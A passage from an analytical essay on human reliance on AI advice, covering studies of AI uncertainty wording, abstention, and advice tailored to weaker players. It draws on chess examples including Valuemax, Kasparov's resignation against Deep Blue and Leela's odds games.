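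*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) changed only the opening phrase of an AI's answers. The study gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants also saw AI answers, half of them wrong, based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot. For one group, a random half of the answers began with a first-person expression of doubt such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". This group agreed with the AI 75 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for people whose answers expressed no doubt, and got 73 per cent of the questions right, compared with 64 per cent. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems like" had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance.

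Confident wording influences people even when it carries no information about accuracy. The effect was much smaller in the medical experiment than in the trivia task, perhaps because participants could read the rest of the answer, follow its links and search the web. Participants without AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet, got 74 per cent of the questions right, about the same as those who saw the AI express doubt in the first person.

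### Displayed certainty

Showing people an AI's confidence does not always make them more willing to agree with it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people read statements and judged whether each was true or deceptive. Each statement came with an invented AI verdict on a scale from −50 to +50, where figures near either end meant high confidence and figures near zero meant indecision. People wrongly rejected confident verdicts that a statement was deceptive. They may have wanted more than a program's verdict before calling someone a liar.

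Displayed certainty can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence about a quarter of a point higher on average, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict did not change these ratings.

The effect of marking uncertainty also depends on where the marks appear. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of marking uncertainty in a model's answers. Marks on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at finding its errors. One mark for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marks on the relations within an answer reduced how often people checked links and searched the web, and people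 may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

These displays measure something different from an engine score, and none of these experiments involved choosing a chess move. Players who know an engine's record might give its numbers more weight.

### When doubt is useful

Relying on a system's confidence makes sense if that confidence is well calibrated and tends to be higher when the system is right than when it is wrong. Suppose that someone using system A from the table can answer 70 per cent of the questions correctly herself, including those on which A's confidence is lower. If she follows A when its confidence is 96 per cent and works out the answer herself when it is 64 per cent, she will get 83 questions out of 100 right, 48 by following A and 35 on her own. She would get 80 right if she always followed A and 70 if she never did. If she could answer only half of the questions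 correctly herself, she should follow A even when its confidence is 64 per cent.

In multiple-choice experiments, Steyvers and colleagues simulated an AI whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. This made people's estimates of whether the AI was right better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, because they knew too little to replace the AI's wrong ones. When people overrode the AI in these experiments, they were right 33 per cent of the time, on questions where the AI was right 39 per cent of the time.

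Doubt also has to appear in the right places. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recordings of the puzzle task and asked whether they would accept the AI's moves. The moves stayed the same, but different groups saw different messages from the AI. Four of the groups could not see the board:

| Message | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
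| Original message | 85.5 | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 85.7 | 79% | 57% |
| With description, and doubt on about half of the wrong moves | 58.5 | 74% | 36% |
| With description, and doubt when the model was unsure | 56.6 | 60% | 50% |

The description did not make the AI seem less confident, but it gave people something to compare with the instructions. The two kinds of doubtful message seemed about equally unsure but had very different effects. In the more successful version, the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to express doubt, which a real system could not do. In the other, they used the model's own uncertainty, which was little or no better than chance at identifying its mistakes. Compared with the description alone, this second version led people to reject many more right moves and only slightly more wrong ones.

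The study measured what people said they would do, and the AI was right on only 36 per cent of the moves. People might respond differently to expressions of doubt from a more reliable AI, or when the result affects them.

Kim and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much accuracy people lose when an AI expresses doubt about a correct answer. First-person doubt lowered the share of people who answered correctly from 92 to 89 per cent when the AI was right, and raised it from 44 to 52 per cent when the AI was wrong. Impersonal doubt had larger effects in both cases, lowering the share from 95 to 83 per cent when the AI was right and raising it from 33 to 48 per cent when it was wrong.

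If these effects were the same for more and less accurate systems, first-person doubt placed at random would help on balance only if the system were wrong more than about 26 per cent of the time. The threshold for impersonal doubt would be about 43 per cent. If a system were right 90 per cent of the time, impersonal doubt on every answer would lower people's accuracy by about nine percentage points. These thresholds are uncertain because they rest on an exploratory analysis of eight questions.

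### When the system declines to answer

An AI can also give no advice when it is unsure. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. In their experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as which credit card to choose. For each one, they made a choice, saw the AI's response and could then change their mind. One group got advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions that they had picked at random from the third to the sixth.

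On the last two decisions, everyone received sound advice that differed from their own first choice. The effect of the earlier refusals depended on how much people thought they knew about finance:

| Participants | Accepted advice, AI always advised | Accepted advice, AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (top 30%) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The fall among the less expert participants was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Among the self-rated experts, the AI's refusals seem mainly to have kept acceptance from falling rather than raised it. When the AI always gave advice, experts who had made a poor first choice accepted it 57 per cent of the time early in the session and 41 per cent later. When the AI sometimes declined to advise, the figures were 61 and 67 per cent.

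Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that the AI's refusals to advise gave self-rated experts more confidence in the recommendations it did make, although people might be expected to trust an adviser more if it speaks only when it has something useful to add. These experts did report less mental effort in dealing with the advice, which could explain why they remained willing to take it. But the researchers estimated that the reduced effort accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

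The AI never gave bad advice in this experiment, so accepting its advice more often could not leave people worse off. The self-rated experts might have become just as willing to accept wrong advice.

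## Why the strongest move can be poor advice for a weaker player

A person can lose by following correct advice if it doesn't suit what they will do next. The third premise of the argument for deferring to a stronger system excludes this case. Several chess studies show what happens when that premise is false because a weaker player cannot find the follow-up that the engine's move depends on.

### Two values for one move

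*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two values that a move can have. In the paper's notation, *s* is the position, *a* is the move and π is a *policy*, which gives the probability that a player makes each move in each position. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

- Q^π∗(s, a) is the expected result of playing *a* in position *s* if play then continues perfectly.
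- Q^πH(s, a) is the expected result of playing *a* in position *s* if this particular person then continues in her usual way.

Stockfish recommends the move it estimates to have the highest Q^π∗. Suppose it advises a club player facing an opponent of about her own strength. Move A sacrifices a rook and wins by force, but only if she follows it with four exact moves. She finds each of them about 80 per cent of the time, so she finds all four about 40 per cent of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), and she loses if she misses one. Move B leads to an ending that is a draw with perfect play. She knows such endings better than most opponents at her level, and wins 60 per cent of them and loses the rest.

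| Move | Value with perfect play (Q^π∗) | Value for this player (Q^πH) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Stockfish will recommend A, although she would do better with B. Whether following Stockfish is costly deference depends on what she would have played without it. Narayanan and colleagues define the gain from a piece of advice as

Δ = Q^πH(s, a) − V^πH(s)

where V^πH(s) is her expected result if she chooses the move herself. Suppose she would play A 10 per cent of the time, B 50 per cent of the time, and otherwise a third move that wins 45 per cent of the time. Her expected result is then 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.52. Advice to play B gains her 0.08, and advice to play A costs her 0.12.

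If she gets advice only once in a game, the best advice is the move with the highest Q^πH, because she will play the rest by herself. But A would be the better advice if Stockfish also supplied two of the four exact moves after it, because she would then have to find only the other two and would win 64 per cent of the time (0.8²).

### Testing advice fitted to the player

To estimate Q^πH for real players, Narayanan and colleagues trained a neural network on 256 million positions from Lichess games. Given a position and a player's rating, the network predicts the player's move and the result of the game. Their method, Valuemax, uses the network to choose the move with the best predicted result for a player of that rating.

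They first tested Valuemax in a simulation. They took 100,000 positions from human games at each of five ratings (800, 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400) and compared the move the person had played with the moves Stockfish and Valuemax chose. The network then played out each game 64 times, imitating players of that rating on both sides. Valuemax did better than the other two at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish was more than 2 percentage points at 800 and about 0.3 points at 2400.

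These are small average gains from changing one move in a game. They may also be too favourable to Valuemax, because the same network chose Valuemax's moves and played out the games. If the network predicted incorrectly how people handle some kind of position, the simulation would not have revealed the mistake.

The researchers also simulated whole games in which the player received advice more than once. For players rated 800, Valuemax's advice remained better than Stockfish's even when the adviser chose up to half of their moves. For players rated 2400, it was better only when the adviser chose no more than about 5 per cent. With more frequent help, Stockfish's advice was better, as in the example where Stockfish supplies some of the moves after A.

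The kinds of position in which advice helped most also varied with rating. For players rated 800, these were often ones where the opponent's king was badly exposed. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that weak players need help to finish an attack, while strong players already know how to deliver checkmate.

In the second test, 20 human players recruited through local chess clubs each played 30 games against the network from set positions. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move. The move that led to the starting position was Valuemax's choice in a third of the games, Stockfish's choice in another third, and a typical human move in the rest.

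Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after Valuemax's moves than after either of the others. In the lowest group, rated 800 to 1600, the differences exceeded 35 percentage points. Players rated 2000 to 2400 did about equally well after Valuemax's and Stockfish's moves.

A difference of 35 points is far more than players could expect in ordinary games, because the researchers used only positions in which they predicted that Valuemax's move would beat both alternatives by at least 20 points. With ordinary positions, they might have needed tens of thousands of games to detect a difference. The study shows that the strongest move can be much worse for a weak player in some positions, but not how common those positions are.

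The network had also predicted a gap of at least 20 points for the strongest players, but that gap did not appear. These players evidently handled the positions after Stockfish's moves better than the network predicted. Narayanan and colleagues note that earlier research found highly skilled play especially difficult to model. This group had only seven players, with about 70 games for each kind of move, so the study could easily have missed an advantage of a few points.

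Players began each game after the recommended move had been made, so the study measured how good the advice was for them but not whether they would have followed it. A player given the choice might well have rejected Valuemax's move, particularly if she knew that Stockfish rated another move higher.

### Strong programs with weak partners

Programs that share a game with a weaker partner face a similar problem. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, observe that people often play an engine's move and then cannot follow it up. They tested programs in a game between two teams, each with a strong and a weak member who could not consult each other. Before every move, a coin flip decided which member would make it. The weak members were copies of Maia set to a rating of 1100, about the 20th percentile on Lichess.

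One of the researchers' programs chose the move with the best average winning chances across all four possible outcomes of the next two coin flips. Its team scored 66.5 per cent against a team led by Leela Chess Zero, although the program scored only 14 per cent against Leela in ordinary chess. Another program scored 0.5 per cent against Leela in ordinary chess, yet its team also beat Leela's. That program did best at hand-and-brain chess, where it scored about 60 per cent as the brain with Maia as the hand.

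Being weaker than Leela was not enough to produce this advantage, since Maia did not have it when it took the strong member's place. The first program's own moves gave up an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning probability, slightly more than the 1.16 that Leela's gave up. Its advantage came from the weak players' moves, which gave up an average of 3.37 points for its partner and 4.21 for Leela's partner. Some of this difference arose because the program also made the game harder for the weak player on the other team.

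All the partners in these games were programs, and the best-scoring program had an exact model of how the others would play. No adviser could know a person that well, but people make similar adjustments for their partners. Hamade and colleagues report that when Hikaru Nakamura plays hand-and-brain with a weaker partner, he often chooses a piece with a move in mind that suits the partner better than the best move would.

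### Lines that people cannot follow

An engine usually shows the sequence of best moves that it expects, called the *principal variation*, along with its score. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, modelled how hard such sequences are for people to find. In the model, the chance of finding the best move depends on how much better it is than the second-best:

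p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap / Δ₀))

The gap is in centipawns, and Δ₀ represents how small a difference the player can detect. Barthelemy set Δ₀ at 100 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. If the best move is 50 centipawns better than the next one, a beginner finds it 62 per cent of the time, an intermediate player 73 per cent and an expert over 99 per cent. The chance of finding the best move in eight such half-moves in a row, including the opponent's, is about 2 per cent for the beginner, 8 per cent for the intermediate player and 95 per cent for the expert.

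Barthelemy converted these chances into *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Over eight half-moves it ranges from 0, when every choice is obvious, to 8, when every choice is a coin flip between the two best moves. Barthelemy treated 4 bits as roughly the most that people can manage. In 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, a beginner would have averaged between 6 and 7 bits throughout, while an expert would have started at around 4 and soon dropped below it. Experts had the most difficulty in positions within a pawn of equality, about 64 per cent of the total.

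These figures come from a model applied to elite games, and no beginners took part. They also measure how hard it is to reproduce the engine's line, not how much a player loses by departing from it. If the second-best move is only five centipawns worse at every turn, the line has very high entropy, but someone who always plays the second-best move will lose little. Move A in the earlier example is dangerous because one wrong move afterwards loses the game. The gaps between the right moves and the alternatives are therefore enormous, so Barthelemy's formula would treat the right moves as easy to find. But a move that wins by force can be hard to see because its point comes several moves later.

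### Equal for the engine, unequal for people

An engine may also give a score of 0.00 to a position that is difficult for people to play. *A Chess Firewall at Zero* (2016) reports that grandmasters had increasingly remarked on engines giving this score in positions that looked wildly complicated to people. The score can arise when both players have to repeat the same moves because whoever deviates will stand worse. Two engines will find the repetition and draw, but people may miss it, and one side's moves may be harder to find than the other's.

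In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) tested whether people score equally from such positions, using 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish scored within 10 centipawns of zero. These positions occurred 16.1 million times in the sample of Lichess games from October 2025. For each position, Park compared White's actual results with those the players' ratings predicted. The difference, or *skew*, was typically about 2 percentage points, favouring White in some positions and Black in others.

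Chance alone would produce some skew, so Park split the accounts into two non-overlapping groups and measured every position separately in each. Within the same opening, a difference of 1 point between two positions in one group predicted a difference of about 0.69 points in the other. After correction for random measurement error, the relationship was close to one to one. The same skews appeared in games from June 2026, including games between accounts not in the October analysis.

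A skew of 2 points is equivalent to a rating advantage of about 20 points, which few players would notice. But 71 of the positions had a skew of at least 5 points in the same direction in both groups. Park illustrates six of these, where results differed from the prediction by 8 to 18 points. Some are sharp, such as one from the Englund Gambit, and others are quiet positions with no immediate tactics.

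The side that did worse also took longer to move. In positions with large skews, it spent 4.2 seconds on its next move, adjusted for the time limit and move number, while the other side spent 2.5 seconds. In similar positions with little skew, players took 3.2 seconds.

Park could not determine whether the positions themselves are harder for one side. Players choose their openings, and those who enter a line as Black may have studied it beforehand while their opponents have not. The favoured side also moved unusually quickly, which fits this explanation. If preparation explains the results, a line that scores well for people who have studied it may not do so for a player who adopts it on an engine's advice. Most of the games were also fast, and the skews might differ when players have hours to think.

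### Revealed moves and warnings

A player may also have trouble after a recommended move because she did not work it out herself. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment in which Poulidis, Ge and colleagues gave different kinds of help to about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed the best move at certain critical moments, which the researchers call an *action signal*. In others, it gave an *attention signal*, which warned the player that the moment was critical but did not suggest a move. The players also had some games without help.

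Revealing a move to players improved the decision at hand, but they made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed, which the researchers call the "uncharted waters" effect. Warnings improved the immediate decision by less, but players also played better on later moves. Both kinds of help were better than none, even counting the mistakes after a revealed move.

Those mistakes have at least two possible explanations. The best move may have led to positions that were too hard for the player, as move A does. Or players may have stopped thinking once they saw the answer, which left them without a plan for what came next. One participant admitted to getting lazy and trusting the revealed moves without calculating. In Narayanan and colleagues' study, players started after the recommended move whichever method had chosen it, so the results can't be explained by differences in how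 hard they had thought about that move. That study is therefore better evidence that some strong moves lead to positions that are too hard for weaker players. The experiment by Poulidis and colleagues suggests that people may also be less prepared for a position if someone else chose the move.

Expert players who were warned that a strong move existed, but not shown it, got over 70 per cent of the benefit of seeing the move. Less experienced players gained less from the warnings, presumably because knowing that a strong move exists does not help a player who cannot find it. A warning also takes time to act on. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a pilot about to collide with another aircraft, who needs to be told which way to turn.

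### Choosing what to recommend

An adviser that may stop helping partway through should consider how the person will manage alone. It could choose advice to suit her, or tell her what the advice requires and let her decide.

Fitting the advice to the player requires a good model of how she and her opponent play. Move B is a good recommendation only because opponents at her level make mistakes in the ending. Against a grandmaster, she might win with A if she found the four moves, but she would almost never win with B.

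Advice fitted to a player's ability is also harder to check. A player who runs move B through Stockfish will see that it gives up a forced win, but she would see the same thing if the adviser had made a mistake. Stockfish's record of winning games gives her no reason to trust the adviser's estimate of her abilities. To trust that estimate, she would need evidence that players like her get better results with such advice.

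Advice that suits a player today may keep her from improving. Narayanan and colleagues warn that their method could steer learners away from the difficult positions they need to practise. If the club player always avoids sacrifices because she handles them badly, she probably won't get better at them.

An engine could instead state the follow-up that its advice assumes. It could show the player that A wins if she finds four exact moves and loses otherwise, and that B is safer. She could then use what she knows about herself, for example that she studied this sacrifice last week. Barthelemy likewise proposes that engines should convey how hard their recommended lines are to play.

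Showing her the whole line in advance would be of limited help, because her opponent may not follow it. If the opponent has three reasonable replies at each of the next three turns, she has 27 lines to remember. An explanation may not help her learn either. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* reports that, in the 12-week training study, the button that reduced students' progress revealed the move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

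The same choice arises whenever the value of advice depends on what people do afterwards. Suppose that a course of four tablets a day cures 90 per cent of patients who take every dose and 30 per cent of those who miss some, while a single injection cures 70 per cent. For a patient who has an even chance of taking every dose, the tablets offer a 60 per cent chance of a cure, so the injection is better. The tablets are worth recommending only if her chance of taking every dose is above two-thirds. A medical system may know far more than she does about both treatments, but she may be the better judge of whether she will remember to take the tablets.

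## How people respond to a stronger opponent's moves

Unlike a good adviser, who chooses moves that a player can follow up, an opponent does best with moves that the player will answer badly. If the player cannot tell whether a move is good, she may rely on her beliefs about the opponent. For example, a player who sees a strong program give up a bishop might decline to capture it only because strong programs rarely give bishops away. It is hard to tell how often people reason this way, because players also make mistakes by miscalculating.

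### A game that Kasparov resigned too early

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played six games in New York against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that it examined about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov won the first game. In the second he aimed for a blocked position, which programs usually played badly, but Deep Blue steadily outplayed him. On move 45 it attacked his queen with a rook (45.Ra6). If he exchanged queens he would soon lose at least a piece, and he resigned.

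Within hours, people analysing the game on the internet found that he could probably have drawn. Instead of exchanging queens, he could have moved his queen near the white king (45...Qe3). This leaves a black bishop undefended, and White's queen can take it. Black then moves his rook out of danger, to a square where it can shield his king (46...Re8). His queen is now attacking White's bishop. If White moves the bishop away, the black queen can check the white king again and again. The king cannot escape the checks, so the game is a draw by *perpetual check*.

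White can try to give the king more room by advancing a pawn (47.h4). Two press columns disagreed about the right reply. Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, thought Black would lose by taking the bishop at once and would have to make a pawn move whose purpose becomes clear only many moves later. The Spectator (1997) gave a line in which Black takes the bishop and still draws. Deep Blue's programmers had the machine analyse the queen move, and after several minutes it evaluated the position as a draw.

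Later engine analysis has mostly supported a draw. *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, a 2017 discussion on a computer chess forum, recounts that the engine Rybka had once found a promising winning attempt for White. Stockfish 8 then found an improvement for Black and scored the resulting position 0.00. One contributor still insisted that White wins in every line, and another reported that Kasparov's later book calls the position lost. Even if White could win with perfect play, Deep Blue might well not have done so, since it evaluated the position as a draw.

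Kasparov explained at the time why he had missed the drawing move against Deep Blue: "It played so brilliantly I didn't think to check it" (Hartston, 1997, *Kasparov gets the blues in half-time draw*). After the match he told reporters that he had expected such a strong machine to rule out a perpetual check (Weber, 1997, *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*). If these accounts are accurate, he deferred to Deep Blue's apparent assessment of the position because he thought it could calculate further ahead than he could. If the position was a draw, he lost half a point by deferring.

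Mig Greengard, who worked for Kasparov for 14 years, gave Foo a similar account for *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014). Greengard said that against a person, a player in that position might think the opponent had miscalculated and try the move, but that the computer got "the benefit of the doubt". His account makes the relevant comparison between human and computer opponents, but it comes from an aide 17 years later. Kasparov's own explanation is firsthand, but it makes him look better than the possibility that he looked for a draw and could not find one.

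Kasparov thought that only the world's best players could have found one of Deep Blue's bishop moves (37.Be4), and he could not understand how the same machine had missed an easy draw by perpetual check. His reasoning, as he described it, overlooked how uneven a program's abilities can be. A person who can find the bishop move will often see the draw too, but a program may not. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that Deep Blue could search far enough ahead to see the consequences of the bishop move, while the perpetual check lay a few half-moves beyond its search.

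Even strong trust in Deep Blue was a weak reason to resign, because resigning was certain to score nothing. If Kasparov had seen the queen move and given it a one-in-20 chance of drawing, he could have expected an average of 0.025 points from playing it, since a draw scores half a point. Playing on would have taken only a little more time and effort. A player deciding whether to take a sacrificed bishop has a harder choice, because taking it could lose a game that he might otherwise have saved.

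### The odd move in game 1

According to a popular story, a programming error the day before led to the resignation. Near the end of game 1, in a lost position, Deep Blue made a strange rook move on its 44th turn, and lost one move later. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, told Foo that the machine had been evaluating a move that would have prolonged the game, but a bug made it switch at the last second to a random one. Boyd reports that the writer Nate Silver later argued that Kasparov took the move for a sign of "superior intelligence". On this account, Kasparov began game 2 overestimating how far ahead Deep Blue could see.

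Campbell is a good source on the bug because he helped build the machine, but not on how Kasparov interpreted the move. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to find the logic in it. He called the rest of his account a theory and said he did not know whether it was true. Kasparov replied through Greengard that the move had no effect on his later play. Kasparov's website repeats the story in *Man vs Machine*, but that page contains a stray "citation needed" tag and seems to be copied from an encyclopedia, so it does not count as his testimony.

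Kasparov's statements in 1997 also fit the story poorly. He told reporters that he had expected the computer to make certain kinds of mistakes, that he had been right in game 1, and that the mistakes then stopped. Schaeffer and Plaat describe him as exuberant after game 1, in which Deep Blue played just as he had expected. These accounts suggest that the shock came during game 2. Greengard also places it there, when Deep Blue declined a trap that Kasparov was sure a computer would fall into.

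### Difficulty, fatigue and suspicion

Kasparov may have resigned because he failed to find a difficult move. Grandmasters watching the game agreed at first that his position was lost. A contributor to *Deep Blue*, another forum discussion, remembered that several people spent all night with every computer they had before they convinced others that the position was drawn. When Kasparov's team told him about the queen move over lunch the next day, he thought for five minutes before he accepted that he had missed a draw. He could have resigned even if he had ignored his opponent's reputation.

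Kasparov was also under strain. The Independent's *Chess* column judged that he was "too demoralised to spot it". After the match he asked for a longer schedule with more rest. Tiredness built up over the match could help explain his collapse in game 6, which he resigned after 19 moves, but it can explain little about game 2, played on the second day. The strain of defending a bad position for hours explains game 2 better. That strain is also compatible with deference, since a discouraged player may be quicker to assume that the opponent has seen everything.

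After game 3 Kasparov suggested that people might have been helping Deep Blue, which IBM denied. He argued that no machine could both find the brilliant bishop move and miss the draw. He learned about the draw only after resigning, so this argument cannot have influenced his decision. He may have had a vaguer suspicion during the game, but if he thought a grandmaster was checking the machine's moves, he had even more reason to trust them.

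The moves can be explained without a human helper. Schaeffer and Plaat report that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, instead of its usual three, because its search had found a problem with the move it first preferred. In *Deep Blue's cheating move*, Albert Silver (2015) gave three leading engines the position in which Deep Blue had prepared the bishop move with a pawn capture, and all three chose the same capture. *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (The Conversation, 2017) recounts that IBM added to the suspicion by releasing the machine's full logs late and refusing a rematch.

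Kasparov's account is believable but impossible to test, because he played the game only once and nobody can find out how he would have responded to the same moves from a person.

### Chess with a piece missing

An ordinary engine is poorly suited to *odds chess*, the handicap games in which Leela Chess Zero starts without one of its pieces and still beats grandmasters. When an engine is a knight down, nearly every move loses against the best replies, so its evaluation gives little basis for choosing a move that a person would find hard to answer.

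Leela's developers added a setting called *contempt*, which makes the chess program evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker and more likely to make mistakes.

Suppose the chess engine Leela is a knight down and can either exchange queens or retreat a piece to avoid the exchange. After the exchange, the opponent needs 20 sound moves to win and finds each one 99 per cent of the time, so the chance of at least one serious mistake is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰). The retreat worsens Leela's position but makes it so complicated that the opponent finds each sound move only 95 per cent of the time, which raises the chance of a serious mistake to about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). An engine designed for opponents who reply perfectly will exchange queens, while one designed for opponents who make mistakes will retreat.

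Leela sometimes plays objectively worse moves because they work better against people. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows it retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this objectively worsens its position. It also steers for unusual pawn structures that people have little experience with. The article compares this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random cannot be exploited, but gains nothing from an opponent who always throws rock. Throwing paper every time beats that opponent, but would lose to one who noticed and switched to scissors. In an account of Leela's matches, Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that when Leela gives odds, keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves.

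The developers also trained networks specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human play. The network could learn from these games which positions such players handle badly. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says that a longer search used to make the odds version weaker, because it found refutations of its own best traps that a human opponent would often have missed.

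The project's own reports give these results against strong players:

| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Time for each player | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, from February 2025 | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 39 | 11 | 9 |
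| Rook | Titled players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 9 | 5 | 3 |

In early 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive fast games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. The project reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games against strong players, after which the organisers gave the players an extra second a move. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest grandmasters at fast chess, then won the prize with a total score of 20–14. He lost more games than he won on his first day, and said that earlier practice against Leela at full queen odds had helped.

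People do much better with more time. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that when its program starts without a rook, it performs like a player rated 2909 in three-minute games and 2321 in slow ones, although it moves quickly in both. The project also estimates that, in slow games, a player rated about 2400, the level of an international master, would break even with the program when it starts without a rook, and a player rated about 2600 would break even when it starts without a knight.

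Some of the online results may make Leela look stronger than it is. The player who compiled *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suspects that people who start winning regularly stop or choose a smaller head start, while people who lose keep trying. Players may also copy Leela's fast pace and think less than they would against a person. A commenter suggested that players resign early because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. Such a resignation could look like deference when the player only wants a new game. The Jerusalem event is better evidence on this point because it paid prizes for wins and draws.

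### Exploited mistakes and belief

Leela's wins show that a program can exploit human mistakes, but they do not show that people believed its moves were good. The games that Leela won in Jerusalem were decided by complicated tactics, which masters can usually spot if they have enough time. A player who overlooks a tactic has trusted his own mistaken calculation. If he takes a pawn that turns out to be bait, he has even acted against the assumption that a strong program would not give a pawn away for nothing. The compiler of the online data writes that playing Leela feels like playing while tired, with one blunder after another.

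The best strategy against Leela, simplifying into a winning ending, also requires players to trust their own judgement. The five people who won at rook odds in Jerusalem all did this. In a 2015 match against Komodo, an engine without Leela's special training, a player did well by forcing exchanges, according to ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs*. Remembering to trade pieces when ahead also helped a beginner, who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela on about the tenth attempt. Leela started without its bishops and knights.

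Deference could still affect some of these games. Leela often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes well for its opponent. In Jerusalem, weaker players accepted these draws, while stronger ones played on. The results alone don't show whether a player who takes a draw when a rook ahead is deferring to Leela's strength or has correctly judged that he would probably lose if he played on.

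### The same moves with a different label

Researchers could test whether beliefs about an opponent affect people's responses by showing everyone the same moves and changing only who they say played them. They might give players chess positions in which the opponent has just sacrificed a piece, with half of the sacrifices sound and half unsound. They would tell half the players that Stockfish made the move and the other half that a club player did, and allow everyone the same time. If players took 70 per cent of the unsound sacrifices from the club player and 50 per cent of those from Stockfish, the Stockfish label would have led them to decline a free piece in one out of five unsound sacrifices.

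Researchers need to include sound sacrifices to judge whether the label also helps players. If players who see Stockfish's name decline more of these as well, they might be better off overall, since real engines seldom give pieces away by mistake. Researchers should also ask players to evaluate each position before they reply. A famous name could make players nervous or more careful without changing their opinion of the move, so only a changed evaluation would show that they believe the move is better.

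No published chess experiment of this kind seems to have used an engine as the opponent. The closest well-known study varied what players believed about their opponent's sex. In *Checkmate?* (2008), Maass, D'Ettole and Cadinu had 42 pairs of men and women of matched ability play online. Women played about as well as men when they did not know their opponent's sex or wrongly believed they were playing a woman. They did much worse when they knew they were playing a man. This suggests that a label can affect play, though the cause may have been anxiety about a stereotype. However, in a far larger set of tournament games, Stafford (2018) found that women did better against men than their ratings predicted.

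A study in Delft approached the matter from the other side and tested whether players could tell what kind of opponent they had. Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, had 24 players each play eight five-minute games, two against each of four opponents. Every opponent took ten seconds a move, so that speed would not give it away. After each game, the player said whether the opponent had been a person or an engine:

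| Opponent | Judged human | Judged an engine |
|---|---|---|
| Human player | 34 of 48 games | 14 |
| Maia, which imitates human play | 33 | 15 |
| Stockfish, weakened | 18 | 30 |
| Stockfish, full strength | 12 | 36 |

Players judged Maia much as they judged the real person. They often recognised Stockfish by its precision or, when it was weakened, by strange moves with no obvious purpose. But similar blunders led some players to conclude that they faced a person and others that they faced a program set to play badly. Expectations of how machines play have also changed. In 1997 Kasparov suspected human help because a move seemed too subtle for a machine, whereas Delft players took subtle, accurate play as a sign of a machine.

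The study does not show how beliefs affect play. Participants thought for longer and made slightly better moves against full-strength Stockfish, but its moves also put them in different positions, which could explain the difference. A comparison within the Maia games would be fairer, since after 15 of them the player was convinced that the opponent was an engine. But players gave their verdicts only after the game, so how the game went could just as easily have shaped their beliefs.

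### Move 37

Go has a famous example of a move that people could not judge. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when players usually prefer the third or fourth. A commentator on the English broadcast at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply and lost the game.

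Professionals now admire the move, but its reputation is partly due to AlphaGo's win, which gave people who could not evaluate the move at the time better reason to trust it. Nothing suggests that Lee lost because he trusted the move too much. He had to answer a good and unfamiliar move from a stronger player, which is difficult regardless of whether he trusted it.

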